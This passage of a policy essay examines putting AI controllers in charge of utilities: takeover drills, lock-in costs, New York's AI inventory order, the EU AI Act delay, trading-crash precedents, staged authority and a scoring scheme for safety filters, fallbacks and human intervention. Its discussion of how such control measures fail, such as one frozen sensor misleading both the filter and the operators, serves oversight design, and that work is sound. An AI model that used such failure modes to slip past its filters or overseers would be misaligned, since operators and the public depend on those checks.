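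San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has asked for something similar. It wants regulators to make driverless car companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and test them with the city in discussions and on the road. It pointed out that in June 2025, six months before the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. After that warning, a drill could have measured how well the company responded to dispatchers. The regulator's proposed first decision in the case, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covered permits, exemptions, airports and specially built vehicles, but not disaster planning.

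### Deciding before the emergency

Supporters of AI control can answer much of this by pointing out that people can be in charge of an emergency without acting during it. People can decide beforehand how much reserve the grid must hold, which districts lose power first, and when the AI must hand over to a fallback controller. This is the "human in command" role that Sharma and Pursiainen describe. It is the only kind of human control available when a grid has three seconds before load shedding, and grid operators already rely on it when they set protective relays.

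People can step in by pausing a service, as Waymo did twice in San Francisco in November 2026. On 18 November, it paused service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, it paused all service in the city from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The second pause required no remote assistance, hotline or tow trucks because the cars were not carrying passengers through the storm.

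However, people can only decide beforehand how to handle dangers they expect, and they may handle even those badly. The fireworks on 4 July 2026 were scheduled in advance, but KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. The mayor then asked the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

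A taxi company can also suspend its service with little risk to anyone's safety, but a water company has to keep supplying its customers through a storm. For a utility, deciding in advance means choosing a more cautious way to operate, such as filling reservoirs before a storm or keeping more power plants on standby. This works best for emergencies that can be forecast. Substation fires happen without warning, so the rules for them have to be in place every day.

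Advance decisions therefore replace only some emergency interventions. Grid operators can set the rules for the first few seconds and then use the next 15 minutes to correct any mistakes that result, so they will still need the skills to make those corrections.

### Measuring real takeovers

The most useful experiment would compare operators who have supervised an AI controller for a year with operators who have run a similar plant themselves. Researchers would give both groups the same unexpected faults in a simulator and record how many people in each group regained control in time. If the groups did about equally well, worries about lost skills would look exaggerated. If the group that supervised the AI did much worse, researchers could repeat the test with operators who had also run the plant without AI one day a month, to see whether that was enough practice.

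One successful drill would be little evidence that staff can reliably take over from the AI. By the same arithmetic that applies to controllers, a utility would need about 60 unannounced takeovers without a failure to be confident that its staff fail less than 5 per cent of the time. A company with 43 plants could reach that number in under a year and a half by holding one drill a year at each plant, but the result would apply to the company as a whole, and one badly prepared plant could go unnoticed.

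The next large power cut in San Francisco will also test Waymo's changes. In the December 2025 outage, its cars averaged nearly two long stops each in the affected area, and a dispatcher waited almost an hour for help. The changes will have worked if, in a similar outage, a larger fleet makes far fewer stops and the company answers every emergency call within 30 seconds and moves the cars promptly. The public could judge this only with data on where each car stopped and for how long. SFMTA wants that information released, but Waymo treats its regular reports on stopped cars as confidential.

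## What follows when AI is put in control before these conditions are met

Few utilities will wait for 60 clean takeovers, let alone decades of clean emergencies, before they use a controller that already saves them money. Most will decide whether to use AI while they still fail some of the four tests, and the decision may get harder to undo each year the AI runs.

### How a utility loses its way back

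AI control saves money from the first month because the pumps use less electricity. A serious failure may not come for decades. In the meantime, the utility keeps paying for operators who could run the plant by hand and for the spare equipment they would need. After a few years without a serious failure, a manager may see both as waste.

Suppose a water company's AI saves $1 million a year in electricity and chemicals. The company also employs ten operators, at $100,000 a year each, mainly so that it can run the plant without the AI. While they are there, it can switch the AI off and lose only the $1 million a year. If it doesn't replace them as they retire, the saving doubles to $2 million a year, but going back would then require training ten new operators and buying equipment. If that costs $3 million, or $600,000 a year spread over five years, removing the AI is worthwhile only if the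 company expects it to cause more than $2.6 million of harm a year. Managers would now keep an AI that they expected to cause $1.5 million of harm a year, though they would have rejected it at the start.

Staff cuts also raise the expected harm, because fewer people can step in if the AI fails. These cuts can add up without anyone planning them, since each unfilled post saves money by itself. If a regulator has passed the savings on to customers, removing the AI will also mean raising their bills.

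There is good evidence of early savings but less evidence about what follows. Swissgrid reported results within a year of switching on its autopilot. K-water still has staff on every shift at Hwaseong, so AI does not always lead to job cuts. A company could also lose its manual skills without dismissing anyone, through the wave of retirements that Bochman expects. There seems to be no documented case of a utility that wanted to remove an AI controller and couldn't, so the Carnegie paper's warning about the cost of changing course remains a forecast.

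### New York asks its utilities what they use

New York's regulators have begun to collect information that could test this forecast. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The inquiry starts with the utilities' own descriptions, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. After that they must report twice a year and say whether each model is generative or uses older kinds of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

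The commission issued the order before any utility had filed a list, so its warnings are its reasons for requesting the lists, not findings. The commission worries about false outputs, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and about the consequences for the safety and reliability of the state's infrastructure. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a kind of threat that did not exist a few years ago. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some of the utilities' work with AI had already benefited New Yorkers.

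Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, replied that it uses AI to improve customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. National Grid said it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the list, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation. Neither company mentioned letting AI operate equipment. Most of the regulators' examples were also advisory, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines.

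The "growing dependency" in Walton's headline therefore seems to concern tools that inform people. A utility can stop using software that reads drone images and send out inspectors again, as long as it still employs them. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a demand forecast and a pump controller would appear on the same list. To find out whether utilities are losing the ability to work without AI, the commission would have to ask whether each system's output controls equipment, how many employees could do the task without the system, and when they last did. With two reports a year, the commission could see a steady fall in the number of such employees within two or three years, probably while the utility could still reverse it.

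Complete lists may take longer than 60 days to compile. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in New York City's agencies. His follow-up three years later found some progress but still no complete inventory of the city's AI tools (City & State New York, 2026). Those audits covered city agencies, not utilities, which may keep better records.

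### Europe's 16-month delay

The European Union has detailed rules for infrastructure AI but has put off applying them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Critical infrastructure is on that list, according to the National Law Review. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU product-safety laws.

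EU legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to check compliance weren't ready on time. That is fair, since a company struggles to prove it has met a requirement when nobody has published a way to measure it. But utilities can keep installing AI controllers before the duties apply. McCann FitzGerald advises operators to use the extra time to prepare, though they don't have to.

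The exemption for systems already in use could matter for longer than the delay itself, because one of the regulation's recitals extends it to later copies. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the deadline can keep selling that controller afterwards without meeting the duties, until it changes the design significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to release controllers early and then avoid significant changes, including those that would improve safety. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems limits the problem and may cover many municipal waterworks.

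The delay also weakens injured people's claims. For nearly all of the first year in which the revised Product Liability Directive applies, the high-risk duties will not apply to a newly sold grid controller, so a victim will have to prove a defect without relying on a breach of those duties.

The same regulation relaxed a duty that affects control rooms more directly. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

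### Automated trading and the rules that came after it

Stock markets let computers trade at high speed without adequate safeguards, and added safeguards only after expensive failures. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to the two US market regulators' joint report that September, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, in which the seller also considered price and time, took more than five hours.

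The Dow Jones index fell at one point to about 9 per cent below its previous close. A Chicago exchange's system then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Some shares had sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those before the crash.

Regulators acted quickly. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute trading halt for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In November it adopted a rule requiring brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. These pre-trade limits were already compulsory when Knight Capital, a large trading firm, nearly bankrupted itself on 1 August 2012.

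Knight's engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 began sending orders and didn't stop when customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 orders, and it lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those fail too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and merged with a rival within a year.

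Knight's loss shows the risk of relying on a written rule. A water company could likewise have a chlorine limit in its manual, an alarm that nobody reads and a safety filter that checks the wrong reading. Knight's failed repair is also a reason to rehearse withdrawing an AI controller, since the obvious first step can make things worse.

In trading, the company that gives a program access to the market must check the program's orders. A grid operator could similarly require an automatic limit where a battery connects to the grid, outside the control of the battery's owner and software vendor. The 2010 selling program also resembles a learned controller with a badly chosen objective, because it hit its volume target exactly but did not account for its effect on the price.

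The trading halt applies much less well to utilities. A stock exchange closes every afternoon, and a pause of five seconds or five minutes mostly delays trades. When a water company stops pumping, people keep using water. A full reservoir lets engineers stop the pumps for some hours, but a grid has no such pause. Nor can anyone undo a blackout afterwards, as the exchanges did when they cancelled trades.

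Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, when share prices fell steeply, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who couldn't get a price for a halted share struggled to price the funds that held it. Safety filters on neighbouring parts of a grid could cause similar trouble if each one blocks a command that another part needs.

Supporters of deploying AI first can fairly point out that markets survived these failures, and that automated trading made shares cheaper to trade for many investors. Prices recovered much of their fall within half an hour in 2010, and Knight's owners bore most of the 2012 loss. But a water company's customers would bear much of the harm from a similar failure, and some might not recover.

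### What a utility can do in the meantime

A utility that fails some of the tests can refuse to give AI any direct control, as participants in the Athens Roundtable proposed for advanced AI. Its operators then stay in practice, and no AI command reaches a pump without a person seeing it. The utility loses the most by refusing where operating conditions are too complex for fixed rules, and it still has to check whether the equipment it buys has AI built in.

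Staged authority is a compromise in which the AI earns control gradually. The table shows how it might work for a controller that doses coagulant at a water plant.

| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Calculate doses that nobody uses | A year that includes a flood, with nearly all errors on the engineers' list of expected failures | None, since the AI controls nothing |
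| Advice | Propose doses to an operator | Operators find few serious errors, including in test cases with deliberately wrong advice | Operators approve the deliberately wrong advice |
| Narrow control | Move the dose up to 10 per cent from the conventional controller's | The limits hold when testers replace the AI with a program that tries to break them | A breach, or a rising number of blocked commands |
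| Wide control | Set any dose within physical limits, except in floods | Successful takeovers in unannounced drills, before anyone considers control in floods | A failed drill, or the loss of trained staff |

Swissgrid followed a rough version of this when it moved from a system that gave advice to an autopilot for its slower reserves. Some of the early stages could take place in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision before selling it. Every member state must have one running by August 2027.

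Success at one stage is limited evidence of how a controller will perform at the next. A controller that has only changed doses by 10 per cent has never had to make a large correction, and ten dry years would not show that it can handle a flood. A utility should therefore base the AI's authority on the conditions it has tested, not on how long the AI has run. The utility also needs to keep its manual staff and spare equipment until the AI has passed the last stage, because it cannot return to manual control without them.

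Another possibility is to limit the AI to reversible actions, but this works only if the utility can reverse the effects as well as the command. A battery that charges at the wrong time can start discharging a second later, with little harm done. An operator can quickly reconnect a transmission line but can't undo a blackout caused by disconnecting it, and no one can pump spilled sewage back out of a river. Small reversible actions can also add up, as when an AI drains a reservoir a little each hour.

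A utility that requires a proven fallback has to pay for a second controller with separate sensors and test it in bad conditions. Montana's legislators removed this protection from their bill. For most water systems, it probably gives the most safety for the money.

Sometimes a utility may reasonably accept the risk. A town with three water operators and no applicants for a fourth post might be safer with an imperfect AI than with nobody on duty at night. The council could openly accept the risk by publishing the failures it expects, who would suffer from them and how it would pay for the damage, and by setting a date to reconsider. Residents could then object before the AI takes control. If the council instead lets the AI take over as operators retire, it runs the same risk without having voted on it.

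### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

No law or standard specifies how a utility should combine the four tests. The analysis below is original, and its cases and scores are illustrative. Each controller scores 0 to 3 on each test, where 2 is adequate. A strict rule requires at least 2 on every test. An offsetting rule requires only that the scores total at least 8, so a strong result on one test can make up for a weak result on another.

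The argument for offsetting comes from treating safeguards as a series of barriers. If they fail independently, the number of accidents a year is

c × m × u

where c is the number of dangerous commands a year, m is the share that the limits miss, and u is the share of those that nobody corrects in time. With 10 dangerous commands, limits that miss one in 100 and people who miss one in ten, the result is 0.01, or one accident a century. If the controller turns out to give 20 dangerous commands a year, limits that miss only one in 200 would restore the same level of safety.

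Multiplying the barriers' failure rates understates the risk if one fault can make several barriers fail together. Suppose there are ten dangerous commands a year, and one in 50 comes while a frozen level sensor is giving both the safety filter and the operators a false reading. Those commands alone would cause 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years, however good the filter is the rest of the time.

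In the first illustrative case, an AI decides when a 20-megawatt battery charges and discharges. The battery's owner can't list everything the AI might do when electricity prices are unusual. But the battery's hardware caps its power and temperature, a fixed rule takes over if the grid's frequency leaves its normal range, and the grid can easily handle losing 20 megawatts. The contract requires the owner to pay for any damage.

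The sewer-pump controller runs the pumping station from the earlier example, where staff have nine minutes to respond in a storm. The AI uses only a few sensors, so engineers have tested it thoroughly. A filter limits the water level, and the city has accepted responsibility in writing. But the station has no fallback controller, and the nearest worker lives 20 minutes away.

The language-model agent can connect and disconnect transmission lines without anyone's approval, and nobody can list every sequence of actions it could take. A program checks each action in a simplified model of the grid that leaves out some voltage effects. Operators might have only seconds to correct a mistake. The grid company is legally responsible and can afford to pay.

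| Controller | Foreseeable failures | Enforceable limits | Assigned responsibility | Workable intervention | Total | Strict rule | Offsetting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery dispatcher | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Fails | Passes |
| Sewer-pump controller | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 | Fails | Passes |
| Language-model agent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Fails | Fails |

The strict rule seems excessive for a single battery, whose owner doesn't need to foresee every odd decision because the hardware limits what any of them can do. But if 38 such batteries ran the same software and all switched from charging to discharging at full power, the grid would suddenly have 1,520 megawatts too much. The owner of a fleet would need a limit on the total, or much better knowledge of how the software fails.

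Offsetting gives the wrong result for the sewer pumps. Grease or rags can foul the level sensor in a storm, which would feed the filter false readings when staff have the least time. To save electricity, the AI may let the water rise higher before it pumps, leaving staff even less time. If that halved the spare volume, they would have four and a half minutes. The strict rule rejects the controller and also points to a cheap repair, a float switch that starts the pumps at a set height without using the AI, the filter or the level sensor. With a working float switch, the station could score 3 for intervention and pass under both rules.

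A conventional controller at the same station would also fail the strict rule, and the station needs the float switch with either kind of controller. That is a reason to fix the station before adding an AI controller, which may leave less time to respond.

Assigned responsibility accounts for three of the agent's five points, but it fits the offsetting rule poorly because it isn't part of the barrier formula. A wealthy, well-insured company could therefore raise its total without making the grid any safer.

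A mixed rule that requires at least 2 for responsibility and a total of at least 6 on the other three tests handles the three cases better. The battery passes with 7, the sewer controller fails with 5 until it gets its float switch, and the agent fails with 2. But if the sewer station's filter had scored 3, the controller would have reached 6 and passed even though nobody could step in, so the rule also has to reject any system that scores zero on a test. Limits should make up for weak intervention only if the two don't rely on the same sensor, power supply or vendor.

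The grid company could also give the agent less authority instead of trying to raise its scores. It could, for example, limit the agent to 20 switching plans that engineers have studied. With 10,000 possible equipment failures, checking every plan against every failure would take 200,000 simulations for one state of the grid. Computers can run that many, but nobody can check ten trillion sequences of actions. The company would still need a fallback for the seconds after a bad choice.

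All these rules depend on who gives the scores. A utility that wants the savings may score a doubtful 1 as a 2, so a regulator or an independent engineer should do the scoring. They would also have to repeat it, because a controller's score can fall even if its software doesn't change. If the city stops testing the float switch, or the battery's owner buys 37 more batteries, the earlier pass no longer applies.
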